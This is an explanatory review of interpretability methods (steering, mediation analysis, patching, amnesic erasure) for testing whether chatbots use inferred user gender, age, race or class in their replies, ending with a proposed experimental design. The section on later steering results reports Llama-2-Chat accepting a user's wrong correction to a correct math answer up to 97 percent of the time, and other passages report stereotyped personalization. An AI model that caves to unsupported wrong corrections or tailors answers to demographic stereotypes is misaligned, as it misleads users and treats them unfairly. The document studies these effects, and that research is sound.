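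Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chatbots with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best reading directions had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best reading direction had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect, though for sentiment the two were about equal. The steering comparisons held side effects constant, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

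If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the model may still use the attribute. Successful steering is also limited as evidence. TalkTuner displays readings from its reading probes but steers with its control probes, so its best steering results support a different direction from the one behind the readings on the user's dashboard.

### What a successful push shows

The test shows that pushing Llama-2-Chat's activations in certain directions can change its replies in the expected way. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle" in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). They argue that showing that the model itself computes with the concept requires further evidence, because the direction may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut.

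An instruction in the prompt has the same limitation as steering. Adding "Answer as you would for a child" changes the reply, but it doesn't show that the model was already treating the user as a child.

What matters for ordinary use is roughly a product:

effect of the user's cues = shift along the direction caused by the cues × change in the reply per unit of shift

Steering estimates only the second factor. If a typical message shifts the activations by 0.1, steering by 8 could change the reply every time even though the user's own cues have almost no effect through that direction. The formula also holds only if replies change in proportion to the shift, which may not be true for large shifts.

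### Weaknesses of the test

The questions were chosen to be sensitive to the attribute, and some presuppose it. One is a request for tips on "staying independent as I age", and others are about shaving facial hair or wearing makeup at the office. This choice is reasonable, because a test of whether an attribute can affect replies needs questions where it could matter, unlike a temperature conversion. But the success rates apply only to questions like these and don't measure how often the attribute matters in everyday use.

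GPT-4 also had to choose a reply even if the two hardly differed. This alone can't produce a high score, because the order of the replies was random. If steering had no effect, GPT-4 would be correct in about 15 of 30 cases, and the chance of 28 or more successes would be less than one in a million. However, in a forced choice, an emoji in the greeting can count as much as a completely different recommendation. The test also compares replies steered in opposite directions, so the score could be high even if steering in one direction did nothing. A comparison with the unsteered reply would have shown whether both directions had an effect. Chen and colleagues do report one graded result, in which the prices of suggested cars and New York apartments rose as they steered the model harder toward upper class.

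Strong steering may also put the model in a state that no conversation would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a tiny artificial network that adds up three units and answers "A" if the sum is positive. Real members of class A activate the first or second unit, while the third stays at zero for every real input. When the researchers add the mean difference between the classes to one member of class B, the network answers "A", but only because the third unit switches on. The network never uses that pathway on real inputs, so the apparent confirmation is misleading. The researchers also found that interventions of this kind moved real models' activations outside their natural distribution, which can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference.

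Chen and colleagues' plots of age conversations at layer 26 indicate that a suitable push along the control probe's direction stays within the natural distribution, while a push along the reading probe's direction leaves it. This may be another reason the reading probes steered worse. But a plot of one or two dimensions can't rule out unnatural combinations of values in the thousands of other dimensions. A simple precaution would be to limit the push to the distance between the two groups' average activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a more elaborate method, which moves activations along the curved surface where natural ones lie instead of in a straight line.

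The evidence also lacks a comparison with unrelated directions of equal size. The best defense is that steering along a random direction would probably have failed the test anyway, since nothing about it would make one response suit women and the other men. But for the same reason, passing a random-direction control wouldn't prove much.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect at equal side effects. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one, so this is an easy test to pass. As a harder control, *SteerCheck* also built 320 directions from the original training pairs after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Four of these had a larger effect than the original direction, so the original missed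 the significance threshold set in advance. However, all four pointed in much the same direction as the original, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so they still contained part of what swapping the labels was supposed to remove.

For user attributes, a topic direction would be more informative. Researchers could take conversations in which all the users are women and subtract the average activation for conversations about camping from the average for those about clothes. If steering along this direction also made GPT-4 pick the reply as "female", the model could have produced the original result without representing the user's gender.

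Finally, the push might promote gendered words directly. Whatever researchers add to the residual stream at layer 25 stays there unless a later layer cancels it. At the end, the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the stream with that token's output vector u. Leaving aside the later layers and a rescaling step, the push changes a token's score by

N (v · u)

If v is aligned with the output vectors for "necklace" and "sundress", steering with v makes those words more likely no matter who is asking. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, across 24 families of concepts, steering was stronger when the concept was aligned with the model's output in this way.

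Some of the changes are hard to explain with a few favored words. When steered toward less schooling, Llama-2-Chat described DNA as a special book of instructions and RNA as a messenger. The false claim about flights to Hawaii also involves more than vocabulary. Still, one favored word early in a reply can redirect the rest, because the model continues from what it has already written. Steering only while the model processes the user's message would reduce this problem.

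### Later steering results

The forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* describes a more convincing experiment, which uses the same Llama-2 model and the education direction. In each of 1,000 exchanges, the model has solved a grade-school math problem correctly, and the user insists on a wrong answer without giving a reason. In a follow-up, the model's answer is wrong and the user's correction is right.

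| Push | Model accepts a wrong correction | Model accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Toward "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Toward "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction, equal size | no change | 85% |

This design avoids several of the weaknesses above. The problems given to the model are unrelated to the user's schooling, the outcome doesn't depend on a forced choice between two replies, and the random push had no effect.

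It's less clear what the direction represents. Without steering, the model accepted right corrections 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Steering toward "educated" shrank the difference to 2.5 points, because the model accepted nearly every correction. It may have been deferring to a user it took to be educated, but the direction may also represent formal politeness. In the examples that Chen and colleagues printed, replies steered toward college-educated users open by thanking the user, while those steered toward less schooling open with "Hello!" and use emojis. Steering toward politeness could make the model accept more corrections, whatever it represents about the user. A good control would be to steer with a politeness direction built from users with the same education.

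One reader objected that deferring to a competent user is reasonable. The author replied that the user had offered no argument, and that the model's concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most, so it probably wasn't rechecking the math. Whether the deference is reasonable doesn't affect the claim that the model uses the attribute. The experiment lacks a condition in which users write like educated or uneducated people and nobody steers the model. The author also acknowledges that the results come from one old model on one task.

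In follow-up experiments to *What gives you away*, steering toward higher socioeconomic status raised salary recommendations by 141 percent across three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The researcher reports no control direction for this result, and a direction associated with wealth could easily make larger numbers more likely directly. The size of the effect also suggests that the steering went well beyond the natural range. By comparison, the significant salary gaps between groups averaged $342 in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, which used different models and real conversations.

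*Reading Between the Prompts* comes closer to ordinary use because the stereotyped answers appeared before any steering. In the conflicting conversations, the researchers steered Gemma toward the group that the user had stated. The share of answers to indirect questions that reflected the female group fell from 8.6 percent to zero among men who had talked about stereotypically female items, and from 26.3 to 8.6 percent among non-binary users who had talked about the same kind of items. We would expect these drops if the stereotyped reading had caused the answers. But steering toward "male" could also override a stereotype that had affected the answers in some other way. Steering also didn't always work. For children who talked about older adults' interests, surprisal still indicated "older adult" in 99.6 percent of conversations.

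Steering is also unreliable for reasons largely unrelated to whether a model uses a concept. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering toward some concepts had the opposite of the intended effect. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the training pairs differ in a consistent direction and the two classes are clearly separated. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also links class separation to successful steering across several model families. Synthetic conversations that exaggerate the differences between groups should separate them unusually well, so Chen and colleagues' high success rates may partly reflect their data.

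### What happens without a push

A direction can strongly affect a model's output when used for steering and still have little effect without steering. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) computed an expertise direction from statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." Steering along it made answers to professional questions more complex. In a hiring task, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.3 percent of candidates without steering, 98.9 percent when steered toward expertise and 41.2 percent when steered the opposite way.

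They then added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" to the question without editing the activations. They report that the expertise reading changed with the user's gender and race, while the reading level of the answers mostly didn't. Socioeconomic status affected both. The gender and race result is shaky, since a figure caption describes the differences between those groups as not significant. But it fits the product above, because a direction with a large effect per unit of shift may have no visible effect if the user's cues barely shift the activations along it.

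Conversely, cues associated with a group can change the replies even when the group itself has no clear role. In *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026), GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests for workplace documents in two styles. One style had more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and "we", which earlier research has found more often in women's language. Across four models, requests in this style tended to get simpler replies, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies also tended to be less formal. Mirroring of the request explained only part of the effect, since the request's complexity accounted for at most 34 percent of the variation in the reply's complexity.

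Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender, because a small Llama model encodes names and style in nearly the same places. But if the models were acting on an inferred gender, a woman's name should have had some effect. The simpler explanation seems to be that the models responded directly to style, unless they treated the signature as a placeholder.

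Outsiders can't steer commercial models whose activations are private, but they can compare what such a model infers about a user with the advice it gives. In August 2026, the researcher who ran the salary experiment did this with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the researcher asked the model to estimate their incomes only afterwards.

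Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. Its salary advice differed by only about 2 percent, at about $147,500 for the first user and $145,000 for the second. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to give a figure, though it pointed to Aspen and boarding school as cues.

The result was similar for names. In made-up stories, a character called José earned around $42,000 and Wei around $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the model assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

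Suggestions about taste did change. A cheerful book request with an emoji was more likely to get romance, and a blunt one was more likely to get science fiction or thrillers. Travel advice emphasized safety and wellness more for users who seemed feminine, and adventure and nightlife more for those who seemed masculine. The researcher guesses that post-training, the later training that shapes how a model responds to people, has left the stereotypes in place but limited when they can affect a reply. They would then influence replies less where doing so would look like discrimination than where it could pass for personalization.

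That is plausible, but these were small, informal tests. The income question came after the advice, so Gemini may have estimated the incomes only when asked. A sensible adviser would also base salary advice mainly on the job, so the model could give nearly equal advice without withholding anything. The book requests differed in tone as well as in the gender they suggested, and a cheerful message might get lighter book recommendations whoever sent it.

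The comparison with the 141 percent also pits small steered models against much stronger unsteered ones. Running the small models on the Aspen and double-shift conversations without steering would show how much of that effect a user's own words can produce.

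## Which causal tests would show use in ordinary conversation?

Comparing the advice that the two users receive would measure only the total effect of their words. The word "Aspen" might raise a salary figure by itself, whether or not the model has inferred the user's class. To separate the word's direct effect from any effect of that inference, researchers have to change the internal state and the message independently. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen state, patching copies the state from one conversation into another, and erasure removes it. Garg describes the wording floor as complementary to such interventions, since it shows how far a probe's score can be trusted but not whether the model uses what the probe detects.

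### Mediation: how much of the effect passes through the reading?

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to language models and explained it with an example from medicine. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, a mediator that affects the disease too. In a chatbot, the cues in a message correspond to the drug, the model's internal representation of the user's class corresponds to the aspirin, and the reply is the outcome.

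Suppose two users ask how much to spend on a laptop. Their messages are identical except that one mentions a double shift at a warehouse and the other a weekend at the family's ski chalet. Researchers run the model four times, and in two of the runs they combine one user's message with the other's internal reading. The prices are invented:

| Message | Internal class reading | Suggested price |
|---|---|---|
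| Double shift | Left alone | $600 |
| Ski chalet | Left alone | $1,000 |
| Ski chalet | Held at its double-shift value | $700 |
| Double shift | Set to its ski-chalet value | $850 |

The total effect is the change in price when the message changes and nobody touches the reading. The direct effect is the change when the message changes but the reading stays fixed. The indirect effect is the change when the message stays the same and only the reading changes, to the value it would have had with the other message:

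total effect = 1,000 − 600 = $400

direct effect = 700 − 600 = $100

indirect effect = 850 − 600 = $250

The claim that a model uses a user attribute in ordinary conversation is about the indirect effect, which is how much the model's output changes when the probe's reading moves exactly as far as the user's own words would move it. Steering doesn't measure this effect, because the researcher chooses how far the reading moves.

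The direct and indirect effects add up to $350, not $400, because the reading changes the price by $300 when the message mentions a chalet but by $250 when it mentions a double shift. The sum won't always be close to the total effect, but Vig and colleagues found that it was in the models they studied, which surprised them because those models aren't linear.

Their example concerns a character in a sentence, not a user. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it has when the word is "man". Much of the effect passed through relatively few of the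 model's components.

Mediation analysis can underestimate a user model's effect, because the direct effect includes every route that the researchers didn't block. If the model also represents class along a second direction, or attends to the words "ski chalet" again while generating the reply, fixing the probe's reading at one token doesn't block those routes. Researchers therefore need to hold the reading fixed at every token after the cue, including those in the reply.

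The test can also give a positive result when something other than a user model causes the effect. The $250 difference depends on whatever the direction encodes. If the direction encodes luxury as a topic, the chatbot could suggest a more expensive laptop because the conversation is about chalets, without inferring anyone's social class.

### One emoji and a turbulent flight

One case in the forum study of minimal pairs on Llama-3.2-3B comes close to holding the probe's reading fixed. A user asks for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding one emoji flips the gender probe's reading from "male" to "female", and the reply talks more about anxiety and offers more reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the activations back toward "male" along the probe's direction, the emphasis on anxiety disappeared.

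If the emoji had changed the reply only by some other route, such as its cheerful tone, we might expect the change to survive the steering. But the steering went past the probe's original reading. The probe's logit for "male" was 2.0 for the message without the emoji. The emoji lowered it by 4.2, and the steering then raised it by 8.4, to about 6.2 (a probability of 0.998). A push that large might remove reassuring language from any reply, especially if the women in the probe's training conversations wrote more warmly than the men. Steering the message without the emoji by the same amount would have tested this.

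Even with these controls, one case could only illustrate the effect. A chatbot's replies to the same message can differ in tone, so a single pair of replies doesn't show that the emoji caused the difference. This message was also far more sensitive to the emoji than most. The author calls it a simple demonstration and declines to generalize from it.

### The mediation analysis in *What Kind of User Are You?*

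Chen and colleagues report a causal mediation analysis on several chatbots and conclude that the user model is causal in all of them. According to their poster, they first used linear probes on synthetic conversations to measure how the user's attributes affected the internal representation. They tested which words mattered by deleting single words from the user's input and recording how much the probe's prediction changed. Then they edited the representation and measured how the replies to 120 requests changed. They report that editing the representation had the same effects as stating the user's attributes in the prompt, and that the suggested prices rose gradually as they raised the represented socioeconomic status.

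These experiments establish that cues change the representation and that the representation changes the reply, but they don't isolate the indirect effect. In the laptop example, researchers could show that the chalet message raises the class reading and that a strong push along the class direction raises the price. They still wouldn't know what the price would be if the reading rose only as far as the chalet message raises it. To find out, they would have to set the reading to the value another user's message produces. The poster also describes no run in which the cues are present and the reading is held fixed, so the direct effect is unknown.

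The match with stated attributes suggests that the edit does something similar to telling the model about the user, and it is a better benchmark than a judge's forced choice between two replies. But the edit and the statement could produce the same result in different ways. The words "I'm poor" could lead to cheaper suggestions because the model attends to the word "poor" while it writes, while the edit could do so by making words for cheap products more likely. Researchers could check this by stating the attribute while holding the internal reading at a neutral value. If the suggestions stayed cheap, the statement's effect didn't depend on that representation.

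Deleting words helps find cues, but like a minimal pair, it doesn't show why a word changes the reading. The abstract also mentions protocols for handling confounding variables, but neither it nor the poster explains them, so it's hard to judge whether they separate class from topic.

### Patching: is the state from the other conversation enough?

Researchers usually use patching to give a mediator the value it takes on another input. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes running the model on both inputs, storing the mediator's output for the alternative one, and then running the model on the normal input again with the mediator held at the stored value.

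*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example of a causal test. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If researchers copy a component's activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence into the Colosseum sentence and the model then answers "Paris", that component matters for recalling the location.

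To test whether a model uses a user's age, researchers could give it two conversations, one beginning "I started school 6 years ago" and the other "I started school 60 years ago", each followed by a request for an exercise plan. They would then copy the residual stream at one layer and token from the second conversation into the first and check whether the plan becomes gentler. The copied vector comes from a real message, so it is within the range the model naturally produces, but its combination with the rest of the first conversation may be new.

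Patching a whole vector from one conversation into another copies the topic, tone and words along with any estimate of the user's age. Prakash and colleagues note that this kind of patching shows where information flows but not what the information is, so they chose inputs for which competing explanations predict different answers. Researchers could do the same for user attributes by copying a vector from an old man's conversation about video games into a teenager's conversation about gardening, then asking for a gift idea. A gift for an older gardener would suggest that the vector carried age, while a game for a teenager would suggest that it carried topic.

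What a causal test shows also depends on the outcome it measures. Van Koevering and Field used 1,034 pairs of requests, each with one version in a style associated with women and one in a style associated with men. They replaced activations from the first version with those from the second and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The changes were largest in the early layers, at 6.4 to 6.6, and declined to 5.4 by layer 22. They conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of style. But KL divergence measures any change, including one that breaks a sentence, so it doesn't show that the reply moved toward the one the other request would have received. The versions also differ in wording and often in length, so patching replaces much more than style.

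The same experiment shows why researchers should check the total effect before looking for a mediator. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified whether the name at the end of a request was a man's or a woman's with 72 percent accuracy, yet the name had virtually no effect on the replies. Without a total effect, there is usually little for a mediator to explain. The comparison is imperfect because most of the paper's results on replies come from GPT-4, not the small model that was probed.

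#### A patch can open an unused path

To avoid copying topic and tone, researchers can patch only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction v, a vector of length 1:

patched activation = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

This gives conversation B the value that conversation A has along v and changes nothing else. Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can change the output in the expected way even if the model never uses that direction. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

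output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals the input, and the information travels through h₃. The number h₁ also tracks the input, but the output does not depend on it. The number h₂ could change the output, but it is zero for every input.

The input 3 has hidden numbers (3, 0, 3). Patching it from the input 5 along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The output changes because the patch switches on h₂, which makes it look as if the patch transferred the input's value. Copying h₁ and h₂ in full gives (5, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3. Grant and colleagues' tiny network had a similar unused pathway, which a mean-difference push switched on.

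Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence about Mary and John at a store that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They searched for directions that encode the order of the names, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name (above 100 percent, it prefers the wrong one on average):

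| What they patched | One direction | The same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a perceptron layer | 47% | 14% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 141% | 128% | 124% |

The effect of the direction inside the perceptron layer depended mostly on a component that the layer doesn't pass on to the rest of the model. Patching the whole layer had no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that this location is less prone to the illusion because everything the model adds at that token has to pass through it.

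This is fairly reassuring for user-attribute probes, which mostly read the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also found their misleading direction by optimizing for its effect on the output, whereas a probe learns only to predict a label. Still, the check takes little extra work. If patching the probe's direction changes the reply a lot but patching the entire vector at the same place does not, the model probably doesn't use that direction.

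#### When a patch does nothing

A patch can also fail because the model stores the attribute in several places. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare (2025)* patched models that were writing short descriptions of patients. Patching one layer could change the patients' gender but had less effect on their race, even when the researchers scaled up the patch. Patching several neighboring layers together worked better for race, which suggests information about race is more spread out across layers. Makelov and colleagues mention another cause, backup components that do nothing until a patch disturbs the main ones. So a failed patch at one layer is weak evidence that a chatbot ignores the user's race.

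### Erasure: does behavior change without the information?

If a model needs an attribute to produce its usual replies, then removing the attribute should change them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They train a linear probe for a property and remove its direction v from every activation x:

x′ = x − (v · x) v

Researchers train a linear probe to predict the property, then remove the direction it uses from the model's representations. Other directions may also predict the property, so they train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common class. Then they measure how well the model still performs.

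They applied the test to BERT's ability to predict words, which was about 94 percent accurate before any removal:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
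| Names of people, places and so on | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The random directions are an essential control because removing 585 directions does a lot of damage whatever they encode. Only the gap between 12 and 56 percent is evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Removing information about where a phrase starts did no damage, although the probe could read it well. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from removing them, though six is a small number for a correlation.

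A model may use a property in one task and not in another. The table shows results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5 percent. A chatbot might use the user's age when writing an exercise plan but not when converting temperatures, so researchers need to test erasure on requests where the attribute could matter.

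#### Removing more than the attribute

A more serious problem, which random directions don't protect against, arises when the attribute is correlated with something the model does use. The probe's direction will then usually contain some of both. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, this happens even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy.

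One of their illustrations is a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation has one value for profession and one for gender, and that the classifier looks only at whether the profession value is positive. In the training data the two are correlated, so the gender probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) and not (0, 1). Consider two people with the same profession:

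| Person | Before removal (profession, gender) | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| B | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Before the removal, the classifier predicted the same profession for both people. Afterwards it predicts different ones solely because of their gender, so the attempt to remove gender has made a fair classifier unfair. Someone who saw only that the predictions changed would wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender before the removal.

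Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers trained not to use the attribute. In one dataset, tweets were labeled with the author's gender, and the task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user. In the other, tweets were labeled with the author's race, and the task was to judge sentiment. Repeated removal brought the classifiers' accuracy below 60 percent on both tasks whenever the attribute and the task were correlated in the data used for removal. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that these classifiers relied on gender and race.

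Elazar and colleagues address part of the problem with a control. After removing a property, they give the model its correct value as an extra input and retrain the last part of the model. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. Performance recovered for most properties, but for grammatical relations between words it reached only 74 percent, so the removal had also erased other information.

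A class probe trained on synthetic conversations can easily confuse class with topic. If the upper-class users in those conversations talk about skiing and the lower-class users talk about rent, the probe's direction contains both class and topic. Removing that direction could make the chatbot worse at planning a ski trip, and the changed reply would look like evidence that the chatbot uses class. Training the probe on conversations in which users of every class discuss the same topics helps prevent this error.

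Zero may be an extreme value for the component along v in real users' conversations, so erasing the component by setting it to its average across many conversations seems better. Researchers should also check that the information is gone, because a later layer may recover the user's class by attending to earlier tokens, which would make an attribute the model uses look unused.

### The closest existing experiment

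*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) combines several of these methods. GPT-4o wrote sets of five-turn conversations in which the assistant's topics stay the same and the user's turns contain either neutral details or cues to one group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a question about playground games. No conversation names the group, and each ends with a request for five movies.

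Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while cues associated with white users changed none. Patching identified the layers that carried the effect. In those layers, larger differences between the activations for the cued and neutral conversations predicted larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. This is limited evidence that the models used inferences about the user, because a more distinctive phrase will tend to change both the activations and the reply more, whatever the model infers.

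Their removal experiment gets closer to use. They averaged the activation differences for each attribute to get a direction v, and changed the activations during generation to

x′ = x − α (v · x) v

On Qwen3-8B, in conversations with both race and age cues, subtracting five times the component along the race direction (α = 5) lowered the share of movies that GPT-4o tagged as associated with the cued race by 0.13. Using a random direction instead changed the share by 0.001. An α of 1 deletes the component, while an α of 5 reverses its sign and makes it four times as large, which is closer to steering than to erasure. The effect grew with α, so it was smaller for exact deletion.

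They also checked whether removing one attribute left another unchanged in the same conversation. Content associated with the removed attribute fell significantly in 7 of 18 settings, and in 3 of those 7 the other attribute's content didn't change. In the clearest case, removing gender from Mistral-7B lowered gender-associated recommendations by 0.17 and barely changed race-associated ones. On Qwen3-8B, race-associated and age-associated content fell together.

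This is good evidence that an internal signal produced by a user's cues affects recommendations. Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer who the user is. A model that has just read about Kwanzaa might recommend films about Black families because the subjects are related, and they acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this association from a representation of the user's race. They also didn't test whether a probe could still read the attribute after the removal.

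### A design for socioeconomic status

Class is a convenient attribute for a better test, because researchers can measure its effect in dollars without needing a judge to compare replies. They would start with pairs of short conversations matched in everyday subject, length and tone. Every conversation would end with the same question about how much to spend on a laptop. In one pair, about a broken washing machine, one user would write that the landlord can't get it fixed before Friday, and the other that the housekeeper can't. Each cue should appear in only one pair, so that a classifier that only counts words can't learn the cues from some pairs and use them to recognize class in others.

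Researchers should compute the class direction from activations at the end of the user's message, with no added sentence, in separate conversations with matched topics. They would compute the topic direction from users of one class who discuss either expensive or cheap things, such as cleaners who work in luxury hotels or in hostels. They would also draw about a hundred random directions and move the activations as far along each one as along the class direction. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* similarly tests its random baseline over the same range of steering strengths as its real vectors.

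For each pair, they would give one conversation the other's class value at every token after the cue, hold it there during the reply, and average the suggested price over perhaps 20 replies. They should choose the layers on pairs that they don't use for the final result. Two explanations then predict different outcomes:

| Experiment | If the model uses the user's class | If the direction only carries luxury as a topic |
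|---|---|---|
| Swap the class value | Price moves toward the other user's | Price moves toward the other user's |
| Swap it after subtracting the topic direction | Price still moves | Price hardly moves |
| Swap it when the cues describe a neighbor | Price hardly moves | Price moves |
| Move along random directions | Price hardly moves | Price hardly moves |

The topic direction may raise the price by itself, since people who talk about luxury hotels may get more expensive suggestions whatever their class. This wouldn't be evidence against a user model, so the test in the second row subtracts the topic direction and checks what remains.

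Unrelated questions serve as negative controls, where swapping the class value should have no effect if the explanation is correct. Examples could include converting 350 °F to Celsius and asking what the first iPhone cost at launch. The iPhone question is especially useful because its answer is a price that doesn't depend on who is asking. If swapping the class value changes the model's answer, the direction probably makes larger numbers more likely, and the laptop result is suspect.

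The number of pairs needed depends on how much the effect varies. If the indirect effect averages $50 with a standard deviation of $300 across pairs (invented figures), researchers need about 280 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Yan and colleagues used 50 pairs per condition. If the swap has no effect, copying the entire residual stream at the same tokens would help explain why. A change in price would then suggest that the model uses some other direction, and no change would suggest that the information takes another route or that the cues don't matter.

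Because pairs written to contain class cues aren't ordinary conversation, the last step would be to test real conversations from people who have reported their income. Researchers would ask the model the same question after each conversation, then compare the price gap between income groups before and after setting everyone's class value to the average. The reduction in the gap would estimate how much the class value contributes in practice. It may well be small, since the salary gaps researchers have found between groups of real users were small.
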